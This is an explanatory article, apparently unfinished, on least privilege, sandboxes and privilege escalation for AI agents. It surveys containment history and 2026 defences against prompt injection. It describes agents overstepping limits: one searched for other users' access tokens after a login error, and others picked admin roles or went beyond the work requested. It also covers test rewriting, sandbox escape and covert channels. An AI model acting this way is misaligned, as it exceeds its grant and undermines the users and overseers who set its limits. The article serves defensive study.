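# Least privilege and privilege escalation in the containment of AI agents

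## Permissions, sandboxes and AI agents: the basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can use tools, see the results and act on them. Many agents run code, so they can do roughly what a person typing commands at the same computer could do. The terms for describing and limiting what they can do come from computer security. A privilege is a right to perform some action on a resource, such as reading a file, and a computer system enforces it. Least privilege is the rule that a program or user holds only the privileges its job requires. Privilege escalation means gaining privileges that nobody granted, whether through a flaw, a misconfiguration or someone else's credentials. In 2026 several agents broke out of the environments their developers had built to hold them, while others strayed outside their task without needing to bypass any controls,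 and the two failures can look alike to an observer.

Suppose a company runs its billing program on a server that forty employees share. The program crashes every night, so Ana, who maintains it, starts an agent on the server and asks it to find and fix the fault. Ana has a user account, which is the identity the server attaches to her actions there. A running program is called a process, and it normally runs under the account of the person who started it, so the agent's commands run under Ana's account. The billing program's code is stored in files, each with an owner and a record of which accounts may read or change it. One of Ana's files contains a credential, in this case the password the billing program uses to log in to the customer database, and any process that can read that file can also use the password.

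Root, the administrator's account on Linux and similar systems, has more privileges than ordinary accounts. A process running as root can read nearly every file, stop other people's programs and create new accounts. All accounts rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and enforces permissions. To fetch data from the disk, a program has to send the kernel a request, and the kernel either carries it out or returns an error.

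Real agents start from much the same position as Ana's. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the OpenAI engineer Wiesen explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has the same permissions as the person using it unless something restricts it. The University of Vermont similarly warns in *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* that, without file restrictions, a command run by Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can reach authentication keys or protected university data on the user's computer.

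### How a system settles a request

Each request to the kernel comes down to who is asking, what they want to do, and what they want to do it to. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* uses the standard names: a subject (a user or a process) requests an operation on an object (a file, say, or a network connection). An administrator can lay the rights out as a grid, the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. If Ana has a colleague, Ben, who works in payroll, a corner of the server's grid might look like this:

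| Process running as | Billing code | Password file | Payroll files | List of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | read, write, run | read | nothing | read |
| Ben | nothing | nothing | read, write | read |
| root | everything | everything | everything | everything |

The grid only describes the rights, so some component has to consult it whenever a program requests access. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, gives the classic account of that component. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly protected its machines by keeping outsiders away. That does not protect against what Anderson called the malicious user, who already has a legitimate account and can write and run programs on the machine. The description fits an AI agent well, even one that is mistaken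 rather than malicious, because it has the same access and the same rights.

Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what the program's user may do. The hardware and software that do the checking must meet three requirements. They must always be invoked, because any program that bypasses the check becomes part of the security mechanism and needs the same scrutiny. They must be tamper-proof, because a program that could alter the check could switch it off. And they must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the check works in every case.

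The third requirement is hard to meet. Anderson checked a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, against all three requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To read or write a file, though, the program had to call the supervisor, the privileged part of the operating system, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended. So the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify. The system also fell short on resistance to tampering, since people who set out to break into it had succeeded a number of times. Today's general-purpose kernels are many times larger than that supervisor.

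Anderson doubted that such break-in exercises could prove a system safe. A team that breaks in may not have found every flaw, and if it fails, the system's security remains unknown. The same caution applies to any test in which an agent tries and fails to leave its environment.

In describing the reference monitor, Anderson also assumed that the system had correctly identified every user, that nobody could get at the hardware, and that the communication lines were secure. For agents, a more important gap is that the monitor checks only whether the account behind a request has the right to make it, and not why the request was made. If Ana's agent opens the password file, the kernel finds "read" in Ana's row and returns the contents, whether or not the repair requires it. Using that password to browse customer records would be an out-of-scope action, meaning one that the agent can take but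 nobody authorised. Ana's row contains no right to change the list of accounts, so an agent that managed to change it would have escalated its privileges.

### Models, harnesses and enforced limits

A language model takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else, such as opening files. When Ana types her request, the harness sends it to the model with a description of the available tools. The model produces text that names a tool and how to use it, for instance to run the billing program's tests. The harness starts a process to do that, and the kernel checks the process's requests as it would any other process's. The harness then feeds the output back to the model as more text. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it. In Codex, the model runs in the cloud and the harness runs on the user's laptop.

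An agent's set of tools can be very small. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) gave the models they tested only two tools, one for submitting an answer and one for running commands in a shell. A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and an agent can use it to start almost any other program on the machine.

Developers usually put that shell inside a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to limit what the code inside it can reach. The sandbox may be a container, which is an isolated group of processes sharing the host machine's kernel, or a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. How well a sandbox protects sensitive data also depends on what else is inside it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that kept the harness and the sandbox in one container, along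 with access tokens, which work much like passwords. Code written by the model ran in the same container, so an attacker who could get the model to read its own environment could obtain the tokens. Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens where code in the sandbox cannot reach them.

If Ana does not want the agent to go online, she can write "do not use the internet" in her request. The model receives this as text, like everything else it reads, and becomes less likely to issue a command that opens a connection. The instruction does not change what the kernel allows. Over a long task, the model may stop following it or treat a software download as an exception. Somebody may also have planted contrary instructions in a file that the model reads, an attack called prompt injection. In all these cases, the connection goes through. Anthropic makes the same distinction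 in its documentation for Claude Code: written instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the harness enforces the permission rules.

Even a rule enforced by the harness can be bypassed. Claude Code lets users forbid particular commands, and the harness compares the text of each command with the forbidden pattern. Anthropic warns that such a rule catches the command as the model usually writes it but "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the same program started in another form does not match. The check therefore fails Anderson's requirement that it always be invoked. Anthropic tells users to turn on sandboxing for limits that must hold however a command is written.

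OpenAI had the same problem when it built the Windows version of Codex's sandbox. The engineers wanted a design that needed no administrator rights, but they could not install firewall rules without them. Their first prototype instead changed the settings that networking tools normally read, so that ordinary downloads failed. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". A program that ignored the settings could still open a connection, and many non-malicious programs would have done so.

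A firewall alone would not have solved it either, because the agent's commands ran under the user's account, and Windows offered no rule that would block those commands without also blocking the user or other uses of the same programs. So OpenAI accepted that setup would require administrator rights and created separate accounts for the agent's commands, including one that the firewall cuts off from the outside network. This made the agent a separate subject with its own row in the grid. Codex now runs with network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. When OpenAI uses Codex itself, it allows connections to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

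The Windows sandbox restricts where the agent can write, but its designers meant the agent to read whatever the user can read, since a coding agent is not much use without access to the user's tools and files. This makes the limit on network access especially important, because an agent that can read a secret does less harm if it cannot send the secret anywhere.

### From confinement to containment

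The confinement problem is how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox, named it in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He described a customer who gives data to a service, which is a program that somebody else owns. Access control can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but it cannot stop the service from passing its owner the data that the customer had to hand over. The customer may never find out, because a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a service that does its job badly leaves wrong answers as evidence.

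Some of Lampson's leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read later. Less obviously, the service can encode a few bits in the bill it sends. It can also signal one bit by opening a file or leaving it closed, which a second program can detect if the system blocks writes to open files. Or it can vary its load on the machine while a program elsewhere measures the slowdown. Lampson sorted the routes into storage, legitimate channels like the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication at all.

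Forbidding a confined program to call any other program is enough to stop all of this. Lampson called this rule total isolation and dismissed it as impractical, because even routine calls to the operating system can leak information. A looser rule, transitivity, allows a confined program to call others as long as each is either trusted or confined as well. The operating system must then be trustworthy, which requires it to block the remaining channels one by one. For the bill and the covert channels, the caller specifies in advance what may go into them, and the operating system enforces those limits, if necessary by slowing the program down. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and suggested a less demanding option of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

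Transitivity matters for coding agents because their commands routinely start other programs. A limit that applied only to the first command would offer little protection. In Codex, every process that a command starts inherits that command's restrictions.

Nearly forty years later, Yampolskiy (2011) defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" in *Leakproofing the singularity*. A later essay by Yampolskiy, *The AI containment problem*, explicitly traces the idea to Lampson. The essay's example of a covert channel is an AI that sends Morse code by controlling a processor's cooling fan. At this stage researchers were worried about superintelligence, and they proposed severe remedies to match.

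In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) treated containing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, as a special case of running untrusted code. Their aim was broader than Lampson's. A container for an AI under test has to stop leaks, but it also has to protect the test by keeping the logs accurate, preventing the AI from removing the monitoring, and ensuring that the hardware is returned to a clean state afterwards. An air gap, which physically disconnects the machine from the internet, does not help with any of these three requirements.

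Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) gave a fuller treatment in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. They used "containment" to mean the barriers that prevent an unsafe AI from falsifying tests, acquiring resources or breaking into other computers while researchers study it. They saw it as a way to test and develop systems that would eventually not need it, rather than as a lasting solution to AI safety. They divided the work into seven subproblems, including the human operators, whom an AI might manipulate, and tripwires, which shut the system down when they detect an anomaly.

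Another of the seven is the trade-off between security and usability. Heavy containment might restrict an AI to a few yes-or-no answers, which hardly anyone would accept during ordinary development. Light containment uses cheap, convenient tools such as virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. Most of the protection around today's coding agents is light by this classification. Babcock and colleagues did not think light measures would contain a superintelligent system, and their evidence about the tools raised doubts even for less capable systems. They looked up major virtualization and sandboxing products in a public database of software flaws, and every one had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years.

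Their argument relied on a prediction that advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and resource acquisition almost regardless of their goals. That prediction is contestable, and they allowed that it might be wrong, but they thought it could still serve as a kind of upper bound on the difficulty of containment. The barriers are worth having even on weaker assumptions, because a prompt injection can turn a harmless agent against its user, and an agent may try whatever routes it finds to finish its task.

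In 2016 Babcock and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious how an AGI would come to run arbitrary code. They could think of only two ways it might happen, which were that its designers had let it write new modules for itself or that it exploited a memory bug in its own software. The assumption that running code would be difficult is now the most outdated, because developers give agents a shell.

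Marchand and colleagues base their threat model, the statement of what an attacker starts with and wants, on this fact. In an ordinary break-in, much of the attacker's work is getting their own code to run on the target, but here the developer has granted that ability "by design". The agent starts with a network connection and a shell inside a container, in most tasks as root. It succeeds if it can read a file on the host machine outside. Root inside a container is not supposed to give root on the host, so there is still a boundary to test.

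The security question for an agent that can run code is therefore what it can reach from where it starts. On Ana's server, without a sandbox, the agent can reach everything in Ana's row of the grid, plus anything the database password gives access to.

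## Least privilege and permissions limited to a task

Ana's agent could reach everything her account could reach, far more than it needed to repair one program. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This rule limits the damage that an accident or an error can do. It also shortens investigations, because when someone misuses a privilege, investigators need to check only the programs that hold it.

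Least privilege was one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder drew from experience, since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Several of the others affect how to apply it. Fail-safe defaults means starting from no access and listing what the system allows. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, and nobody may notice. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, as Anderson's reference monitor does. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier decision, because the rights may have changed in the meantime. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes, held by different people or programs so that no single accident or deception gives access. With agents, the second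 key is usually a person's approval of a command.

### Excess and shortfall

A task t needs a set of privileges N(t), and the agent holds a set G. The excess, G minus N(t), contains the privileges that the agent holds but does not need. The shortfall, N(t) minus G, contains those that it needs but lacks. An agent can easily have both. Least privilege holds exactly when both sets are empty, which means G = N(t). Excess privileges weaken security because a mistaken or manipulated agent can use them, while a shortfall makes the agent less useful because the task fails or a person has to step in.

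Suppose one test of the billing program fails because the code rounds some amounts wrongly, and Ana asks the agent to repair it.

| Privilege | Needed for the repair | Ana's full credentials | Task-limited grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the billing program | yes | yes | yes |
| Change the billing program | yes | yes | yes |
| Run the tests | yes | yes | yes |
| Read the test database | yes | yes | no |
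| Change the tests | no | yes | yes |
| Read the customer database | no | yes | no |
| Change the customer database | no | yes | no |
| Put new code into live use | no | yes | no |
| Read Ana's other projects | no | yes | no |
| Change Ana's other projects | no | yes | no |
| Send email as Ana | no | yes | no |
| Connect to any internet address | no | yes | no |

With Ana's full credentials, G has twelve members and N(t) has four, so the excess is eight and the shortfall is zero. The agent can finish the job, but a mistake or a planted instruction can also lead it to access the customer database and the live system. Ana then writes a grant of four privileges for this task alone, but makes two mistakes. She forgets that the test reads sample data from a test database, so the shortfall is one and the test cannot run properly. She also lets the agent change the tests. The excess is only one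 privilege, but it lets the agent make the failing test pass by rewriting it. Once she corrects both mistakes, G equals N(t).

Giving an agent only the permissions it needs to repair a billing program does not guarantee a good repair, because permission to change the program would also let the agent introduce a fault that overcharges every customer.

The counts also depend on how finely the system divides its privileges. If the only privilege available is "read the database", an agent that needs one table can read every table, but its counted excess is zero. Where several sets of privileges would each be enough for a task, N(t) is one that contains no unnecessary privileges.

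### Why agents strain the principle

Ana could write a nearly exact list because she knew roughly what the repair involved. Many requests to agents are less predictable. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that read untrusted data, sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. A request to email Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late specifies every action. A request to take care of whatever the caterer's email asks for specifies who the email is from but not what to do, so N(t) is unknown until the agent reads the email. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to look. If an attacker has put text into that email, no policy can always separate what the attacker wants from what the user wants.

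A shell makes privileges harder to limit. The privilege "run the tests" in the table is broader than it looks, because a test is a program that calls other code, and the agent writes that code. An agent allowed to run the tests can therefore run almost anything it writes. Users give away the same power through settings that look modest. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule letting the agent run any shell command without asking. Another 43% had such a rule for an interpreter like Python, which gives the agent nearly the same power. Ana's grant therefore works only if something below the shell, such as the kernel or a sandbox, limits which files and connections the resulting processes can use.

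Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent every tool its role might ever need and leave them all in place for every task. Microsoft describes how such grants grow. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job looks read-only. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so somebody adds write access, usually more than the job requires, and nobody revisits the decision. Often nobody has settled whether the agent acts under its own identity or the user's, and after an incident the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised it.

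Agents do not reliably choose the option with fewer privileges. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that they often pick an over-privileged tool when a less privileged one would do. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked the command.

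Finally, credentials tend to remain valid after the work is done. Silverlock points out in *The Agent Access Model* that companies designed service accounts, which are accounts used by programs, for long-lived software such as a payroll system. The keys to these accounts often go unchanged for long periods. An agent may finish in minutes, but a copy of its key can remain in memory or in a log, where someone else can find and use it.

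### Credentials that expire with the task

Silverlock's design, published by the network company Cloudflare, ties each credential to a single run. Somebody first writes a template of rights for a kind of task, such as allowing a reconciliation agent to read three tables and post to one channel. When a run starts, the system keeps only the rights in the template that both the person behind the request and the agent service already have. It then issues a credential that is limited to those rights and expires by the end of the run. The credential works only with a cryptographic key that the harness holds and the model never receives, so a thief who gets the credential alone cannot use it. If the run turns out to need more rights, somebody has to authorise a new run.

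Microsoft recommends a less drastic approach, in which the agent keeps one stable identity with few rights and receives extra rights only while a particular workflow needs them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which lists least privilege as its first principle, recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity. The two recommendations are compatible if the lasting identity carries almost no rights by itself.

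Expiry limits how long an agent holds a privilege, but the agent may need only a few seconds to misuse it. An agent that can read a database and open outside connections can copy a table to an outsider well before those permissions expire. Each permission may look harmless on its own, and *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses such combinations.

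To deal with combinations, Silverlock adds a "Trust Ratchet". The policy names events, such as reading a protected table, and lists the privileges the run loses when one occurs. In his example, an agent fetches a report from a payment processor and compares it with two ledgers. Once the agent reads protected data, it loses its connections to the processor and to vendor support, but it can still post its summary to the finance team. The harness holds the data back until every enforcement point has confirmed the new restriction. During a run, privileges can only be removed. The idea is sensible, but Silverlock reports no test of it, and he expects that a broad ratchet would also block harmless work.

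### Limiting tools by role or by task

A short-lived credential still needs a defined scope. The simplest method is a tool allow-list, where the harness offers the model certain tools and refuses everything else. A list of tool names alone is coarse, because an email tool that can answer a colleague can also send the customer list to a competitor. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore also calls for limits on arguments, such as the recipient or the amount, and on how much data a tool returns to the model.

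Noyan's *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) shows what a company might gain by setting an agent's permissions for each task instead of each role. Noyan used 600 office tasks from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with which of fifteen permissions it needs. He trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict the permissions a task needs from its description, and tested it on the other 100. He gave each permission one, two or three points according to its risk, so an agent holding all fifteen had 31 points.

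Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed an average of 8.65 points, or 28%. Adding the per-task prediction raised the reduction to 26.15 points, or 84%. Both figures include permissions the task needed, and under the combined limits 23% of tasks lacked at least one of these.

Noyan's comparison of models shows a trade-off between excess and shortfall. At the main settings, his small model left some excess in 23% of tasks and some shortfall in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, left a shortfall in only 11% of tasks but an excess in 42%. Before the experiments, Noyan had committed to a standard for real deployment that allowed a shortfall in fewer than 10% of tasks and required an average precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks needed) of at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions.

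The way the permissions were defined was part of the problem. A single permission, for reading databases, accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants. It covers both harmless and sensitive data, so even a better model cannot use it to grant access to only the harmless data.

Noyan also tried rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. When he applied these rules to a department's whole set of permissions, they blocked 31% of the data analysts' legitimate tasks. Across all departments the rules blocked 57 tasks, and 56 of them did not use both permissions in the pair. Removing one permission only after an agent has used the other, much as Silverlock proposes, should avoid most of that loss, but Noyan did not test this.

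### Policies written from the request

Noyan's model chooses from a fixed set of options, but a language model can also write finer rules for each request, which ordinary software then enforces. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system built at Google that works this way. The policy-writing model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and context the developer has marked as trusted, such as file names and colleagues' addresses, but not the contents of emails or files. For each tool command, it specifies whether the agent may use the command, which arguments are acceptable, and why. If Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy lets it send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids deleting anything.

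Tsai and Bagdasarian compared Conseca with fixed policies on 20 file and email tasks, running each five times. Without any policy, the agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. It completed none under a fixed policy that blocked every change to files or mail, 12.2 under a looser one that forbade only deletion, and 12.0 under Conseca. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when its job was only to sort the mail. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small prototype tested on hand-made tasks and a single planted message.

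Keeping untrusted text away from the policy writer protects it from manipulation, but the writer then cannot foresee what a manager will request in an email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The listed task is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy-writing model then proposes allowing the agent to read mail and post to Slack, and later narrows the Slack rule to the user's own account. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

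Progent automatically applies policy changes that narrow an agent's privileges, but requires approval for changes that expand them. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. Replacing P with P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) is a subset of A(P) and an expansion otherwise, so the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. A solver, a program that decides questions of formal logic, checks whether a change is a narrowing, so a planted instruction cannot influence the check.

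This guarantee is limited because the solver compares each policy only with the one before it, not with N(t), which nobody has written down. If the model makes the first policy too wide, every later policy can pass the check and still be too wide. The guarantee also depends on who approves the expansions.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The first policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, and careful human review reduced it to zero. Only 6% of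 policy changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to check.

Most of AgentDojo suits a defence of this kind, because only 20 of its tasks have a plan that depends on data the agent has yet to read. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in tool results could lead Progent's updates to relax the rules. Experiments in *Trident* confirm this, using a new set of 45 tasks called ReplanInject. In nearly all of them, some of the plan depends on untrusted content, and the attack is in that same content. When the testers approved every update, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the model. Even a reviewer who rejected every request that named the attacker's target would have let through 5.8% to 11.9% of attacks. A broadly worded update could cause this, since it can allow the attacker's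 call without naming the recipient.

### Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

An agent that obeys a planted instruction is a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its own privileges for someone who lacks them. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps planted text from reaching the model that decides what to do. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task. A quarantined model then extracts what the program needs from emails or web pages. The system tracks which values came from untrusted sources, and a policy denies calls that depend on those values.

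*Trident* tests CaMeL the same way as Progent. No attack succeeded, but the agent became much less useful. With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 82.5% to 42.3%. On ReplanInject, CaMeL finished 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, the policy denied a call unrelated to the attacker because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

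Other designs that tightly control untrusted data also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. *SPA* (2026) checks an agent's complete plan before any tool runs, tracing where each piece of data comes from and where it goes. The checks reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0.0%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. FIDES labels data by its trustworthiness and hides untrusted values from the planning model. In its strict form, it completed even fewer AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

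Trident, the system the paper proposes, lets untrusted data influence the plan, but only by a measured amount. It splits the agent into three models. The planner chooses actions and never reads untrusted data. A data model reads that data but has no permissions. A policy model writes the rules from the user's request and an administrator's limits, and finishes before the data model reads any untrusted data. Ordinary software checks the output of all three.

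Suppose the user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email. The planner may have the data model check whether the email contains an invoice, and the yes-or-no answer conveys one bit of information. The planner may also have it identify which of three known vendors sent the email, which conveys log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The planner can request the invoice amount and a drafted reply too, but the software keeps these sealed, so the planner can pass them to a tool but cannot read them. The payee's account number comes from the company's own vendor records, so a planted line announcing new bank details can't redirect the payment. The invoice amount does come from the email, and a cap of $5,000 limits the damage if it is false.

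The software counts these answers against an influence budget of β bits, and signals such as "call denied" against a feedback budget of σ bits. With everything else held fixed, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action for the agent. The proof is sound, but the bound is loose in practice. Typical ReplanInject runs used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, and even 24 bits in total would allow almost 17 million courses of action. The budgets never ran out in the main experiments, so the security there came from hiding the text, from the policies and from user approval.

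The results for GPT-4.1 show how the designs differ. For systems that ask for approval, the last column assumes a reviewer who rejects every request that names the attacker's target.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeed, all requests approved | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeed, attentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
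| None | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 4.6% | 35.4% | 11.9% |
| FIDES, strict | 25.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 0.0% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 0.0% |

Trident does well here, but its designers built the benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Trident completed 64.4% of ReplanInject tasks under attack, while FIDES with approvals completed 75.2%. Trident also costs more, at $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with at most about $0.05 for an agent without a defence.

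The designers chose to test older models because newer ones resist the planted instructions in these benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withstood every AgentDojo attack with no added defence. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, 0.09% of planted instructions succeeded against its latest models with the extra safeguards off, compared with 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. The attacks had been tuned on an earlier Claude model. The benefit of limiting privileges therefore depends a good deal on which model the agent uses, but anyone who relies on the model's own resistance has no enforced limit if that resistance fails.

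### Approval prompts and tired users

The zeros in the last column for Trident and for FIDES with approvals depend on the attentive reviewer, and real reviewers are less attentive. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention. The company therefore had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding job, and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

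Anthropic was testing a product that replaces these prompts, and the testers may have cared less than usual because the code was not their own. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and people's files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do to the files. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

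Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability calls for protection that people can apply routinely and correctly. Users answer approval prompts routinely, but not necessarily correctly. In Trident, the administrator's limits still apply after the user approves a request, so careless approval does much less harm than it would in a design that relied on the user alone. Even if the user grants every request, attacks on ReplanInject succeed in at most 4.8% of runs, or 10.0% with the strongest attack that its designers devised against GPT-4.1.

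Asking users for approval less often helps only if the system still asks about the right actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting commands run unprompted inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%. Skipping these prompts is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. In simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who split a large payment into smaller ones succeeded every time when the policy limited only individual payments. Limiting the total stopped the attack completely.

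To replace the prompts, Anthropic uses a second model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and blocks what the user has not authorised. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, though 52 cases is a small sample. In most of the misses, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

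Limiting an agent's permissions to its task does not prevent unwanted actions within those permissions. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than the practitioners had asked. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not protect against attacks that need only the task's privileges, such as one that persuades an agent to favour the attacker's product over other valid choices.

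Tighter permissions can also lead agents to seek workarounds, since agents generally look for another route when the system refuses a request. Users often want this, but in one incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the machine's settings and configuration files for other access tokens without asking for permission.

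## Privilege escalation: gaining access that was never granted

The agent in Anthropic's log that searched for other access tokens after a login error had not yet gained any extra access. If it had found and used someone else's token, security engineers would have called that privilege escalation. Their usual reference is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its entry *Privilege Escalation* covers "techniques that adversaries use to gain higher-level permissions on a system or network". The examples include root, but also a user account with access to one particular system or function, so "higher-level" does not have to mean control of the machine.

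In another MITRE catalogue, which lists attack patterns, *CAPEC-233* (2014) is more specific about how the access comes about. The adversary exploits a weakness and can then "perform an action that they are not supposed to be authorized to perform". Both definitions compare what the program could do before with what it can do afterwards. They also assume an adversary who is after the access, which hardly describes an agent trying to change the date on a web page, but the comparison doesn't depend on motive, so the term can be applied to agents without judging theirs.

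### The forms of escalation

Penetrify's *What is Privilege Escalation?*, a security company's glossary entry, distinguishes vertical from horizontal escalation. Vertical escalation means gaining more power, typically by turning an ordinary user's rights into an administrator's. Horizontal escalation means reaching what belongs to another user at the same level, as when one bank customer reads another's statements. Local privilege escalation is defined by where the attempt starts, with code already running on the machine, and it typically ends with root access.

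Administrators have often treated local flaws as less urgent than flaws that an outsider can exploit over the network, because an outsider must get into the system before exploiting a local flaw. An agent with a shell already has that access, so it can try to exploit a local flaw as soon as it starts work.

On the server that Ana shares with Ben and the others, the terms apply like this:

| What happens | What to call it |
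|---|---|
| An outsider guesses Ana's password and logs in | Initial access |
| The agent, running as Ana, exploits a kernel flaw and becomes root | Vertical escalation, and local |
| The agent finds Ben's password in a shared folder and opens his payroll files | Horizontal escalation |
| The agent takes the database password from Ana's own file and browses customer records | Use of an excessive grant |
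| The agent uses a key stored on the server to log in to the company's mail server | Lateral movement |

MITRE lists initial access, which it describes as trying to get into a network, and privilege escalation as separate goals. A single action can still fall under more than one of MITRE's goals. If nobody meant the agent to use the key to the mail server, logging in with it is both lateral movement and privilege escalation.

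Browsing the customer records, by contrast, is out of scope but uses a privilege the agent already had. Open-Measure's *Privilege Escalation (Dictionary Entry)* distinguishes escalation from "privilege abuse" on this basis. Escalation requires someone to subvert the system so that it "does not function as expected".

The earlier comparison of the agent's privileges, G, with the task's needs, N(t), assumed that the system permits exactly what somebody granted, which is not true when the system has faults. Let E be the set of actions that the system will actually carry out for the agent at a given moment. If the system enforces the grant faithfully, E = G. An agent has escalated when it uses something inside E but outside G. If what it uses is inside G but outside N(t), it is using an excessive grant. E can exceed G because the agent enlarged it, for instance by obtaining root, or because a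 check was missing from the start.

G is the weak part of this definition. People rarely write down everything they mean to withhold, so an investigator often has to infer the grant from the type of account, the instructions or common sense.

### Where the extra access comes from

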